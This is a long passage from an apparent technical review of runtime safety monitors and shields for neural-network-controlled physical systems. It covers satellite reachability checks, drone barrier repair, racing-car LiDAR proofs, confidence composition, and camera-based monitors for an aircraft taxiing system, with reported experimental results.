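Both monitors predict motion from a model, and the satellite monitor also relies on known limits for the thrust. Suppose the satellite's thrusters can accelerate it at up to 0.1 m/s². In 4 s, they can push it up to 0.8 m off its coasting path. If burning fuel has made the satellite 20 per cent lighter, the same thrust can push it 1 m. An unsafe state 0.9 m off the path is then within reach but outside the cone, so the monitor raises no alarm. Later checks start from newly measured states and may still detect the danger, but with less warning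 than the fail-safe needs.

A wrong model can also make the boundary check give the wrong result. If a thruster is stuck open, the model may predict that B stops falling at zero while the real value keeps falling. The monitor could then fail to raise an alarm as the satellite leaves the safe region. Henzinger and colleagues suggest that online checks could be especially useful when the model is inaccurate, but they report no test with altered dynamics. The monitor could detect some of these errors by comparing each new state with the cone it computed earlier, but the published algorithm does not do this.

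One remedy is to build the model's error into the check. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* adds intervals for uncertainty and disturbances to its model of a small car, so the reachable set covers every value in those intervals. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) puts a margin c into the barrier condition for systems that move in steps:

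B(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ)B(current state),

where γ is between 0 and 1. If the model's error never lowers B by more than c, the true next state satisfies the original condition. A larger margin tolerates larger errors but leaves fewer permitted actions.

A barrier can still work when its model of the dynamics is wrong, especially if it corrects actions as well as raising alarms. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports tests of such a filter at 4 m/s on 16 obstacle layouts, with less friction than in the training data. At 85 per cent of the original friction, the planner alone was unsafe on three layouts and the filtered system on none. At 70 per cent, the planner alone was unsafe on seven and the filtered system on one. Zero failures in 16 layouts is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 17 per cent.

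Ames and colleagues give one reason filters can tolerate some error. If condition 3 also holds outside the safe region, where B is negative, it forces B to rise. A filter that enforces the condition therefore steers the system back after a disturbance pushes it out. The satellite monitor does not steer the system back and depends entirely on its fail-safe.

The monitor's proof does not show that the fail-safe will work. Unlike a Simplex region, the barrier does not certify anything about the backup controller, and the engineers supply the value of h. If the satellite is close to the boundary and moving fast towards it, the backup may need more time than h. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the fail-safe may act too late in such cases. Their experiments measure alarms and computing time but not recoveries.

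### Using violations to repair the policy and the barrier

Some monitors need no model because they predict from past observations. In *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2024) fit a polynomial to the most recent states and extrapolate it. The satellite monitor could use such a prediction in place of its cone if it also bounds the error. That bound requires smooth motion and limits on how quickly the motion can change, so engineers still need to know something about the dynamics. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) instead uses statistical tests to collect evidence against a barrier from observed motion.

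Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, use alarms to improve the policy and the barrier. Their first monitor, CertPM, checks the three barrier conditions at each observed state. It estimates how fast B is changing from two successive observations:

(B(x(n+1)) − B(x(n))) / (t(n+1) − t(n)).

If this rate plus B(x(n)) is negative while B(x(n)) is zero or more, condition 3 has failed. The estimate is more accurate when the interval between observations is shorter. A second monitor, PredPM, can raise an alarm in advance because it estimates how soon the system could violate a condition if it accelerated towards the violation as hard as possible.

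The repair procedure runs the system from many start states and collects every state at which the monitor raises an alarm. It then trains the policy and the barrier again on these states, with a penalty for each violated condition. Yu and colleagues tested this on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. They monitored 1,000 runs, retrained the networks and measured the results over 50 further runs:

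| States used for retraining | Number of states | Time in safe states | Time with B ≥ 0 | Time condition 3 held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original networks) | – | 94.0% | 87.0% | 45.4% |
| Unsafe states only | 878 | 96.6% | – | – |
| Alarms from CertPM | 548 | 99.1% | 100% | 90.7% |
| Alarms from PredPM | 1,000 | 99.1% | 100% | 91.7% |

The original barrier failed condition 3 more than half of the time, so it was far from a valid certificate. Using CertPM's alarms improved safety more than using the unsafe states did, although there were fewer alarms than unsafe states. This supports monitoring the barrier together with the policy. A violated barrier condition can point to the states that led a run to end badly, which an unsafe state alone does not show.

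The repaired barrier still does not prove safety. Condition 3 fails about 8 to 9 per cent of the time. More seriously, B never fell below zero, although the drone spent 0.9 per cent of the time in unsafe states, or about one second in each two-minute run. Condition 2 requires B to be negative in those states, so a membership test based on the repaired barrier would have missed all of them.

In a second test, on a simulated ship, the policy was already safe nearly all the time, so the researchers retrained only its barrier. Violations of the barrier conditions became much rarer after two rounds, which used 15,000 and 20,000 monitored runs. Yu and colleagues stress that repair comes with no guarantees and could in principle make a policy worse, although they never saw this happen. They recommend the method for policies that already spend at least 90 per cent of the time in safe states.

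## Monitoring whether the assumptions of a safety proof still hold

The satellite monitor and the other proofs described so far rely on models that they do not check. Some monitors therefore test a proof's assumptions while the system runs. An experiment with a small racing car shows how much can depend on a single assumption.

### A verified racing car

In *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network Controller*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) trained neural policies to steer a model car along a corridor and round a right-angled corner. The car's only sensor was a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances in many directions. They proved that the car never comes within 0.3 m of a wall during a seven-second run at up to about 2.4 m/s, provided it starts within a 20 cm range in the middle of the corridor.

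The proof relies on two models. One describes the car's motion at constant throttle, and the other calculates the length of each laser ray from the car's position and the walls. The second was harder for the verifier, because a ray that points near a corner may hit either of two walls and the verifier has to follow both cases. The real scanner has 1,081 rays, but the verifier could handle only 21 or, with difficulty, 41. It completed proofs for 7 of the 12 policies that used 21 rays.

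All 12 policies then drove the physical car in a corridor with the same dimensions as the model. Each made ten runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. A reflected ray can make it look as if there is no obstacle in that direction. The verifier had divided the start range into short pieces, and it needed shorter ones for policies that reacted sharply to small changes in their input:

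| Policies | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 verified with 0.5 cm pieces | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 2 verified with 0.2 cm pieces | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

About nine in ten runs were safe when the surfaces were covered, whether or not the policy had a proof, but two verified policies crashed in 18 of their 20 runs when the surfaces were uncovered. How easy a policy was to verify seems to predict safety better than whether it was verified, but the training method may explain this. One algorithm produced all five policies in the first row, and its only unverified policy with 21 rays also had nine safe runs out of ten.

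The LiDAR model was the assumption that failed. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five LiDAR rays around the corner. With those rays missing, four example policies stayed safe in 24 to 83 per cent of runs. They could not train a policy that tolerated such faults. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the LiDAR reflections as apparent gaps in the surroundings and treats them as adversarial noise.

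A monitor for this assumption would have to check whether any position in the corridor could produce each scan, and raise an alarm if none could. It cannot just compare the scan with the one the model predicts, because the prediction requires the car's position and the car has no other sensor to find it.

### Combining confidence in several assumptions

Most proofs have several assumptions, and a monitor can often only estimate whether each one holds. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) combines these estimates in three steps.

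First, engineers verify the system and write the condition for safety as a logical formula. It might be "A₁ and A₂", where A₁ means the state lies in the verified region and A₂ means the motion fits the model. If either of two sensors is enough, the formula contains an "or".

Second, they build a monitor for each assumption that reports a probability, and calibrate it. A monitor is calibrated if the assumption holds 80 per cent of the time when it reports 0.8. The calibration replaces a raw output m with

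m′ = 1 / (1 + exp(c·ln(m/(1 − m)) + d)),

and chooses c and d to fit recorded runs for which engineers know whether the assumption held. The fit can penalise overconfidence more heavily than excessive caution.

Third, a rule combines the monitors' outputs. For "A₁ and A₂", the simplest rule is the product M₁M₂, which is correct if the monitors are calibrated and the assumptions are independent. Another rule is a weighted average, which treats each monitor's output as an estimate for the whole condition and gives more weight to the monitor whose output varies less.

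If the first monitor outputs 0.95 and the second 0.2, their product is 0.19. An average with equal weights is 0.58, and one that gives the first monitor a weight of 0.8 is 0.80. Both averages are too high to be the probability that both assumptions hold, which cannot exceed the probability of the less likely one. Whether or not the assumptions are independent, the true value must lie between 0.15 and 0.20.

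Dependence matters more when the outputs are similar. If both monitors report 0.7, the product is 0.49, but the true probability may be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. A common cause of failure, such as a power cut, moves it towards the upper end, so the product is too cautious. With an "or", a common cause makes the estimate that assumes independence too optimistic. If two sensors each work with probability 0.9, the probability that at least one works is 0.99 if they are independent, but only 0.9 if they always fail together.

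Ruchkin and colleagues bound the average calibration error of the product of the monitors' outputs. If each monitor's error is at most 0.05 and its output has a variance of 0.04, the bound is about 0.14. If the outputs are averaged instead, their bound is never below 0.5, however good the monitors are. To apply these results to safety itself, they also require that runs with broken assumptions are rarely safe. Otherwise the monitor is right about the assumptions but raises many false alarms about safety.

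### The mountain car and the underwater vehicle

Both case studies were simulations. The mountain car has to reach a hilltop within 110 steps, but its engine is weak, so it must first roll back up the opposite slope. The hill was sometimes steeper than the proof assumed. The underwater vehicle follows a pipeline and has to stay between 10 and 50 m from it for the next 30 seconds. In a third of its runs, a fin could jam and limit its turns.

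One monitor in each study estimated whether the start state or current state lay in the verified region, and the other searched for model parameters that could explain the last few observations. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a safe moment gets a higher confidence than an unsafe one; guessing would score 0.5. "Overestimate" is the largest amount by which the reported confidence exceeded the actual share of safe outcomes, and a negative value means the confidence was too low throughout.

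| Rule | What it needs | Mountain car: ranking | Mountain car: overestimate | Vehicle: ranking | Vehicle: overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | – | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Model monitor alone | – | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Product | independence | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Weighted average | each monitor's variance | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Product squared | independence | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | −0.04 |
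| Logistic regression | joint records of both monitors | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Bayesian update | joint records of both monitors | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.22 |

Multiplying the two monitors' outputs worked better than either monitor alone and needed no joint data, so separate teams could build and calibrate the monitors. Logistic regression, which fits a formula to both outputs, was less overconfident. The Bayesian update ranked the vehicle's moments best but was badly overconfident about the car. The vehicle's 3,880 data points come from 194 runs, so small differences between the rules may be due to chance.

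For the mountain car, the product was still overconfident at values above 0.9, where an operator would be most inclined to trust the monitor. Penalising overconfidence more heavily during calibration removed it for the vehicle but not for the car. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore suggest using such a monitor as an early warning rather than as the final test of safety.

### Two checks from one proof

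ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, derives yes-or-no checks from a safety proof. The proof relies on a model in which a rule limits the controller's choices and equations describe the motion that follows. ModelPlex turns the rule into a check on each action and the equations into a check on the observed motion.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the first check with a toy car that chooses its velocity v directly, at least every T seconds, and must keep its position p above zero. The check on a new velocity is

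p + Tv > 0.

At p = 2 m and T = 0.5 s, a velocity of −3 m/s passes the first check because the car gets no closer than 0.5 m, while −5 m/s fails. The second check requires the position to change by v times the elapsed time. If the car chose −3 m/s but is at 0.2 m instead of 0.5 m after half a second, the action was allowed but the motion does not fit the model. Real measurements never match a model exactly, so a practical model has to permit a range of motions.

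The main study concerns a neural policy that drives behind another car on a simulated motorway and can brake, keep its speed or accelerate. Let x₁ and v₁ be the position and speed of the policy's car, and x₂ and v₂ those of the car in front. Braking is safe if

x₁ + v₁²/(2b₁) + L < x₂ + v₂²/(2b₂),

where b₁ is the weakest braking the policy's car may have, b₂ is the strongest braking of the car in front, and L is a car's length. If both cars drive at 20 m/s, with b₁ = 4 m/s², b₂ = 5 m/s² and L = 5 m, their positions must be more than 15 m apart. To keep its speed for another second before the next decision, the rear car needs 20 m more. The proof covers trips of any length.

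Prebet and colleagues tested the policy in 1,000 runs that started from states where braking could still prevent a crash. When the car in front braked hard, the policy alone crashed in 99.6 per cent of runs. Hard braking had been rare in its training. Neither of the two protected versions crashed. In one, a monitor replaced each forbidden action with braking, and in the other, a shield selected the permitted action that the policy ranked highest.

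These results support the check on actions but provide little evidence about the check on motion. The shield normally acts only while the observed motion fits the model, since the proof guarantees nothing otherwise. The simulator differed from the model so often that this rule would have switched the shield off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore relaxed the rule and checked only whether the state lay in the region from which braking is still safe.

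The motion check is useful because a "brake" action may not slow the car. In the simulator's original configuration, "brake" only lowered the target speed, so a car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would get a new target of 15 m/s and speed up. A check on motion would detect this acceleration, which a check on actions would miss. The researchers avoided the problem by changing the configuration.

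### Updating the model from data

A proof can also leave some parameters open and let the shield estimate them during operation. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*. Their first example is a train that must stop before a given point. When the controller commands an acceleration u, the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. If B is the strongest braking command, the train brakes at a rate of at least

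θ_low·B − φ_high,

where θ_low is a lower bound on θ and φ_high an upper bound on φ. The proof holds for any correct bounds. With B = 1 m/s², bounds of 0.6 and 0.1 guarantee only 0.5 m/s², so a train at 20 m/s needs 400 m to stop. If measurements tighten the bounds to 0.95 and 0.05, the distance falls to 222 m and the shield lets the train drive faster for longer.

Every update could produce a wrong bound by chance, so the shield starts with a total permitted failure probability, and each update uses part of it. Once the total is used up, the bounds no longer change. Unlike the quadrotor's repeated checks, this method accounts for repeated use of the data.

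To compute an upper bound on a constant, the shield averages n measurements whose random noise has a known standard deviation σ, then adds zσ/√n. For a permitted failure probability of one in a million, z is 4.75. If σ is 0.2 m/s², the margin is 0.95 m/s² after one measurement and 0.095 m/s² after 100. Picking the most favourable measurements would invalidate the calculation, so the shield must choose which ones to combine before reading their values. It also may not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

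Feng and colleagues tested policies with and without shields in five simulated settings. Policies without a shield averaged between 94 and 987 crashes during training, and shielded ones had none. On tracks with unfamiliar slopes, the train scored an average of 9.1 with the adaptive shield, 5.8 with a fixed-bound shield and 9.5 to 10 with no shield. In another task, a robot had to find a bridge across a river at night. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the bank, switch on its lamp and follow the river until it saw the bridge, but with fixed bounds it never learned to cross.

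The guarantee holds only if the real system belongs to the specified family of models and has the specified kind of noise. In the train example, θ and φ must also stay constant, because the shield only ever tightens their bounds. If rain halves the braking power after the shield has learned from dry rails, the shield keeps using the dry values. Another version allows for slopes that vary along the track. It loosens the bound as the train moves away from where measurements were taken, at a maximum rate that the designer must supply.

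### Bounding the true state

The motorway check treats the measured positions and speeds as correct. An interval observer instead calculates a lower and an upper limit for each state variable, and the true value lies between them as long as noise and disturbances stay within known bounds. At each step, the observer predicts both limits from the model, then corrects them with the latest sensor reading. It can also bound variables that no sensor measures. In a numerical example in Xiang (2021), *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems*, the sensor reads one of two state variables and the observer bounds both.

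The observer also needs lower and upper limits on the neural policy's output. Xiang computes each limit with a modified copy of the network. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − 3b, with a between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 1. Its value is lowest when a is lowest and b is highest, which gives −1, and highest when a is highest and b is lowest, which gives 4. The copies apply this rule to every layer.

The resulting limits are correct but can be loose. For example, if two neurons both pass on the same input between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but the copies treat the neurons as unrelated and give a range from −1 to 1. In *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems*, Lan, Zhan and colleagues (2024) find the tightest range by solving an optimisation problem that accounts for these links. They also extend the observer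 to handle disturbances and measurement noise, which Xiang's version leaves out.

Both papers test their observers on simulated adaptive cruise control, in which a car keeps its distance from the one ahead. Suppose the distance must stay above 25 m. If the observer's interval runs from 28 to 31 m, the car is safe. If it runs from 24 to 27 m, Lan and colleagues call the car's safety undefined, because the car may be too close or the interval may be too wide. An alarm here is false if the true distance is above 25 m.

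The same calculation can reveal faults. If the observer predicts a distance reading between 28 and 31 m and the sensor reports 35 m, a sensor or actuator has failed, or the assumed bounds are wrong. Sudden jumps are easy to detect this way, but slow drift is harder because the observer uses each reading to correct its interval. If the reading drifts by a few centimetres at each step, the interval can move with it until it no longer contains the true distance, without any single reading falling outside the predicted range.

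### Assumptions the monitors miss

A monitor built to check one assumption does not detect the failure of another. Checking the corridor's width would not have helped the racing car, because the walls were where the model had them. Checks on motion are broader, since they detect any failed assumption that changes the motion enough, but possibly only after the policy has acted on a bad reading. For policies that use cameras, it is hard even to specify which images the proof should cover.

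Calibration adds the assumption that failures are as common in use as in the recorded runs. Suppose engineers calibrate a monitor on runs in which a fin jams 1 per cent of the time, and it reports 99 per cent confidence that the fin works. That figure equals the share of runs without a jam, so by Bayes' rule the monitor's inputs gave no evidence either way. If the vehicle moves to waters where weeds jam the fin a third of the time, the same inputs should give 67 per cent confidence. The monitor would still report 99 per cent, and the operator would have no warning until someone collected new data.

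Ordinary runs provide almost no evidence about some assumptions. The motorway proof depends on how hard the car in front can brake, which is hard to judge from a trip without an emergency stop. Statistical tests can accumulate weak evidence over many steps, but only about situations that occur. A car could brake lightly to test its own brakes, but this would not reveal its maximum braking. At 2 m/s², it slows at the same rate on a dry road, where it could reach 6 m/s², as on a wet one, where it could reach only 3 m/s².

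## Monitors for an aircraft that taxis by camera

Much of the research on camera-based policies uses TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a taxiway or runway. From each camera image, the network estimates how many metres the aircraft is from the line and how many degrees its heading is off. A simple controller then sets the steering angle in degrees to

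−0.74 × offset − 0.44 × heading error.

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a flight simulator to search for conditions in which the system fails, and found some in which the aircraft left the runway entirely.

In Boeing's version of the safety rule, the aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline and 35 degrees of its direction. A membership test would need the aircraft's true position and heading, but the aircraft has only images and the network's estimates. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, compared the estimates with the true values on 11,108 images. In 38 per cent of the images where the aircraft was pointing well to the right, the network estimated that it was pointing straight. A membership test on the estimates would repeat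 these errors.

### A proof that leaves out the network

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) model only the controller and the aircraft's motion, without analysing the network. They compute the weakest assumption about the network's estimates that keeps the aircraft safe, meaning the one that permits every safe sequence of estimates and rejects only the rest.

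Their smallest model divides the taxiway into a left, a centre and a right strip, and the heading into left, straight and right. The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right. The method works as follows:

1. Check that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is correct.
2. Let the estimates take any value, and mark every move that breaks a limit as an error.
3. Work backwards from the errors, and mark every situation in which the next estimate can no longer prevent one.
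4. Merge situations that the monitor cannot tell apart. If one of them is an error, the merged situation counts as an error too.
5. Remove the errors. The remaining table lists the permitted estimates at each point, and the monitor raises an alarm at any other estimate.

Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight. Three of the nine possible estimates make the controller go straight, including "left strip, pointing right", which is wrong but harmless. If the network reports "centre, pointing left", the controller turns right, which puts the aircraft in the right strip, pointing right. The table then permits only the three estimates that make the controller turn left.

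The table has 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and aircraft. With 101 strips, the table has 301 states, compared with 92,709 in the model, and takes 82 seconds to compute.

### Working without the true position

The assumption can refer to both true positions and estimates, or to estimates alone. The version with true positions is useful for testing and training because it specifies which wrong estimates are acceptable at each position. A monitor on the aircraft normally has to use the version with estimates alone. It infers the position by dead reckoning, from the known starting point and the commands given since.

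In the three-strip model, a monitor without the true position rejects exactly the same estimates as one with it, because each command has only one possible result. The two differ once the position becomes uncertain. Suppose a gust may have left the aircraft either in the right strip pointing right or in the left strip pointing left. A monitor with the true position would permit estimates that lead to a left turn in the first case and a right turn in the second. A monitor without it can permit only estimates that are safe in both cases, and there are none, so it has to raise an alarm at once.

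The guarantee holds for any network and any images, so darkness or a dirty lens cannot invalidate it. It depends only on the model of motion, which is crude. "Straight" covers headings up to 11.7 degrees either side of the line, and the model assumes that an aircraft with such a heading stays in its strip. At 5 m/s and 11 degrees, a real aircraft would drift from the centreline to the 8 m limit in about eight seconds without the monitor raising an alarm.

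A model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a model, confirmed that the monitored system never breaks either limit. But the probability of an alarm approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though it rises more slowly with a more accurate network. With the error rates in the paper's appendix, an aircraft that starts in the centre has a 29 per cent chance of an unnecessary right turn at the first step. After that turn, the next estimate has a 26 per cent chance of triggering an alarm. Including left turns, the chance of an alarm within two steps is about 8 per cent.

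Within the model, none of these alarms is false, because each rejected estimate would lead to a command that immediately breaks a limit. Păsăreanu and colleagues treat an alarm as an abort, but the monitor gives no advance warning, so the abort would have to take effect instantly. A shield could instead replace the command with a safe one, since every state in the table has at least one.

In the other study by Păsăreanu and colleagues, the monitor checks the network's processing of each image, using rules extracted from the network itself. In the test data, 82.1 per cent of images passed. If an image fails, the camera takes another, and the system aborts after a set number of failures. If failures were independent, three in a row would have a probability of 0.6 per cent, but images taken moments apart share the same light and may all fail together.

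The analysis also assumes that the distribution of images never changes. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) split the images by brightness and found that TaxiNet estimated the heading range correctly in 91 per cent of bright images but only 54 per cent of dark ones. For an aircraft with at least a 90 per cent chance of starting centred and straight, the worst-case probability of breaking a limit within 40 steps was 3 per cent in bright light and 55 per cent in the dark. Pooling the images gave 31 per cent, which is far from the figure for either condition.

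### A classifier trained on failing starts

Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal trained a monitor that works directly on images (*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, 2023). For training, they used a method from *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) to find images that lead to failure.

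The method places a grid of about a million points over the aircraft's offset, heading and distance along the runway. At each point, a flight simulator renders the camera image, TaxiNet estimates the position and the controller computes a turning rate. This gives the command for each true state without a mathematical model of the camera. A solver then computes

V(x) = min l(x(τ)) over the next 8 seconds,

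where x(τ) is the state after τ seconds when starting from x, and l is the distance to the runway edge, negative outside the runway. From any state with V(x) ≤ 0, the aircraft leaves the runway within 8 seconds. These states form a backward reachable tube for this particular controller, whereas Lin and Bansal's tube allowed for the best possible control. The tube is a numerical approximation built from sampled images, not a proof.

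Gupta and colleagues computed tubes for 12 conditions, one for each combination of three airports, two times of day (9 am and 9 pm) and clear or overcast skies. They rendered images from 20,000 random states in each condition and labelled an image "failing" if its state lay in the tube. They then trained an image classifier on the 240,000 images and used it as the monitor.

All the tests took place at 5 pm, a time absent from the training data, at the three training airports and two new ones. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) repeated the tests with an improved version of the monitor. A neural network learned the tubes, and the alarm threshold came from conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from the scores of held-out examples. The monitor raised an alarm whenever the classifier estimated the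 probability of failure at 1.9 per cent or more, a threshold chosen so that it should detect at least 99.5 per cent of failing images from the training conditions.

In the table, recall is the share of failing images that triggered an alarm, and accuracy is the share of all images classified correctly. Each cell shows the percentage for clear skies, then for overcast skies.

| Airport | In training data | Recall, 2023 | Accuracy, 2023 | Recall, 2024 | Accuracy, 2024 |
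|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | yes | 91.5 / 92.2 | 95.9 / 97.0 | 99.5 / 98.3 | 90.5 / 94.8 |
| Atlanta | yes | 97.4 / 95.9 | 98.2 / 98.0 | 99.9 / 99.8 | 94.3 / 97.9 |
| Eielson | yes | 93.2 / 93.7 | 97.7 / 98.0 | 99.2 / 98.7 | 98.8 / 98.9 |
| Newark | no | 96.3 / 94.2 | 96.3 / 96.7 | 98.1 / 98.8 | 89.0 / 91.1 |
| San Francisco | no | 90.3 / 90.6 | 89.7 / 90.6 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 72.3 / 70.1 |

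The 2023 monitor missed up to one failing image in ten. Its recall was higher at Newark than at Grant County, so a new airport was not always harder. The 2024 monitor missed far fewer, but its recall was below 99.5 per cent in five of the ten tests. Chakraborty and colleagues had expected this, because the guarantee covers only images drawn from the same distribution as the held-out examples.

At San Francisco the shift mainly caused false alarms. The 2024 monitor misclassified 28 to 30 per cent of images there but missed almost no failing ones. Adding images from the test conditions to the held-out examples raised average recall across the airports from 99.2 to 99.5 per cent, but lowered accuracy at San Francisco from 70–72 per cent to 65–67 per cent.

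Labelling images by their outcome also worked better than labelling them by the network's error. From some states the controller recovered after the network made a large error, while from others a small error grew until the aircraft left the runway. A third approach, which raises an alarm when five separately trained versions of TaxiNet disagree, failed when all five agreed on a wrong estimate.

### What slowing down achieves

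In both studies, the aircraft slowed by 0.01 m/s for every image that triggered an alarm. At Grant County, this cut the share of start states that led to failure from 25.75 to 18.24 per cent with the 2023 monitor and to 14.83 per cent with the 2024 one. Some of the remaining failures start so close to the edge that TaxiNet cannot steer away in time, however good its estimates are.

The braking is also gentle. At 25 images a second, the aircraft loses 0.25 m/s each second, so it needs 20 seconds and 50 m to stop from 5 m/s. Even a perfect 2023 monitor would raise its alarm only about 8 seconds before the aircraft left the runway, or less if the aircraft started in the tube.

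Slowing down may also work better in this simulation than on a real aircraft. In the simulation, turning rate does not depend on speed, so a slower aircraft turns within a shorter distance. A real aircraft steered by its nose wheel turns more slowly as its speed drops, so its path for a given wheel angle stays the same.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tried a backup that replaces the network's estimates with a simulated GPS position after an alarm. This considerably reduced the set of starting states that lead to failure, although they give no figure.

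### A statistical boundary and rules over time

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) combines two existing tools for a similar taxiing system. SYSAI learns a statistical model of which starting offsets and headings lead to safe runs. It starts each new simulation near the estimated boundary between safe and unsafe starts, where another run adds the most information. R2U2 then monitors the system during operation, using thresholds and rules derived from that model.

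About half of the runs at 9 am succeeded when the limit was 40 feet (12 m) from the centreline. Success rates were satisfactory only between about 9 am and 1 pm. The training images were bright, but images from the early morning were dark and those from the afternoon showed the aircraft's shadow. R2U2 also receives the current time, so engineers could add a rule that restricts use of the network to between about 9 am and 1 pm.

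R2U2's rules can cover a period of time as well as a single reading. One raises an alarm if a large heading error lasts more than about ten seconds. Another allows an out-of-range estimate for up to two seconds, and a third limits how often this may happen in 20 seconds. These rules reduce false alarms from brief errors that the controller can correct, but they delay the response to real faults.

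To test camera failures, the researchers placed a black square on the image to represent dirt or an insect on the lens. In many places it had no effect on steering, but the risk was high near the horizon and near the front wheel, where the network probably looks for the centreline. Because an alarm for every spot on the lens would cause many unnecessary stops, the monitor locates each obstruction, weights it by the risk in that part of the image and checks that it persists. It can then switch to dead reckoning, or stop the aircraft and call a remote operator. The researchers do not report detection or false alarm rates, so it is unclear how well the risk weighting separates harmless from dangerous obstructions.

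### Actions that are safe for every possible position

Two more recent methods replace the single estimate with a set of possible positions and permit only actions that are safe for all of them. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, 2025) use conformal prediction to make the network output a set that contains the true position with a chosen probability. They tested this in simulation with a small wheeled robot instead of an aircraft, and the robot's position was one of 15 combinations of offset and heading.

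Larger sets make it less likely that the robot leaves the taxiway, but more likely that no action is safe for every position in the set. If no action is safe, the robot is stuck and needs a backup. When the probability was set to 95 per cent, the robot completed more runs than with an ordinary shield that treated the network's output as correct. At 99 and 99.5 per cent, it was often stuck and completed fewer.

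Even a 95 per cent guarantee at each step is weak over a whole run. If errors were independent, all the sets in a 30-step run would contain the true position only 21 per cent of the time. The shield also changes which positions the robot visits, so the calibration images no longer match the images the robot encounters. Scarbro and colleagues leave a guarantee that accounts for this mismatch to future work.

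*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) computes the set by proof. It assumes an attacker can change each pixel by at most a known amount, and uses a neural network verifier to bound the estimates that the unaltered image could have produced. It then widens these bounds by the network's largest normal error. If the bounds are 3 and 5 m and the normal error is at most 0.5 m, the aircraft must be between 2.5 and 5.5 m from the line. The filter passes a steering command only if the aircraft could still stay on the runway afterwards, wherever in this range the aircraft started. Otherwise the filter picks the command with the best worst case.

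In simulation, an attack drove the unprotected aircraft off the runway, while the filtered one stayed on it. Each step took 0.032 seconds, well within the 0.1-second control interval, but the network's images were only 8 by 16 pixels. The guarantee depends on both assumed limits, and a new runway or fog can exceed either.

### Similar images and plausible errors

If two positions produce the same image, a monitor that uses only the current image must treat them alike. If only one leads off the runway, the monitor either misses a failure or raises a false alarm. Gupta and colleagues found nearly identical images on either side of the tube's boundary, and most of their classifier's errors occurred there. They suggest also using earlier images, which could distinguish positions that the aircraft reached by different routes.

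The classifier is also limited to the conditions in the simulator. One test runway had yellow lines that confused TaxiNet, and the monitor detected these failures poorly because no training runway had such lines. A detector of unfamiliar images might help, but *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) found that in camera-based landing, such a detector can reject images the network handles well. Engineers have to recompute the labels whenever they retrain TaxiNet, and computing a tube took about 15 hours in the 2024 study.

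An estimate can also be wrong but plausible. In clear morning light, TaxiNet sometimes treated a marking at the side of the runway as the centreline, and the aircraft steered towards it. As the aircraft lined up with the marking, the estimates could look like those of a normal run and so pass rules about their range or duration. To account for this, Rober and colleagues' method would have to allow for an error of several metres, and its range of possible positions would then cover much of the runway.

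The dead-reckoning monitor can detect this kind of error because it estimates position from the commands, not the camera images. But its errors accumulate. An unnoticed heading error of one degree moves the aircraft 8 m sideways over about 460 m. GPS does not drift in this way, and comparing its position with the network's estimate throughout the run would reveal an error of several metres. Chakraborty and colleagues use GPS only after the image classifier has raised an alarm, so it cannot catch failures that the classifier misses.

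## Learned world models and states unlike the training data

The safety rule for the taxiing aircraft uses two quantities, offset and heading. For many robot arm tasks, nobody can list the quantities that matter. For example, a robot that pulls a wooden block out of a tower has to judge contact, friction and balance from camera images. Some engineers therefore train a neural network to represent the state, and compute the safe region in that learned space.

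### A safe region in latent space

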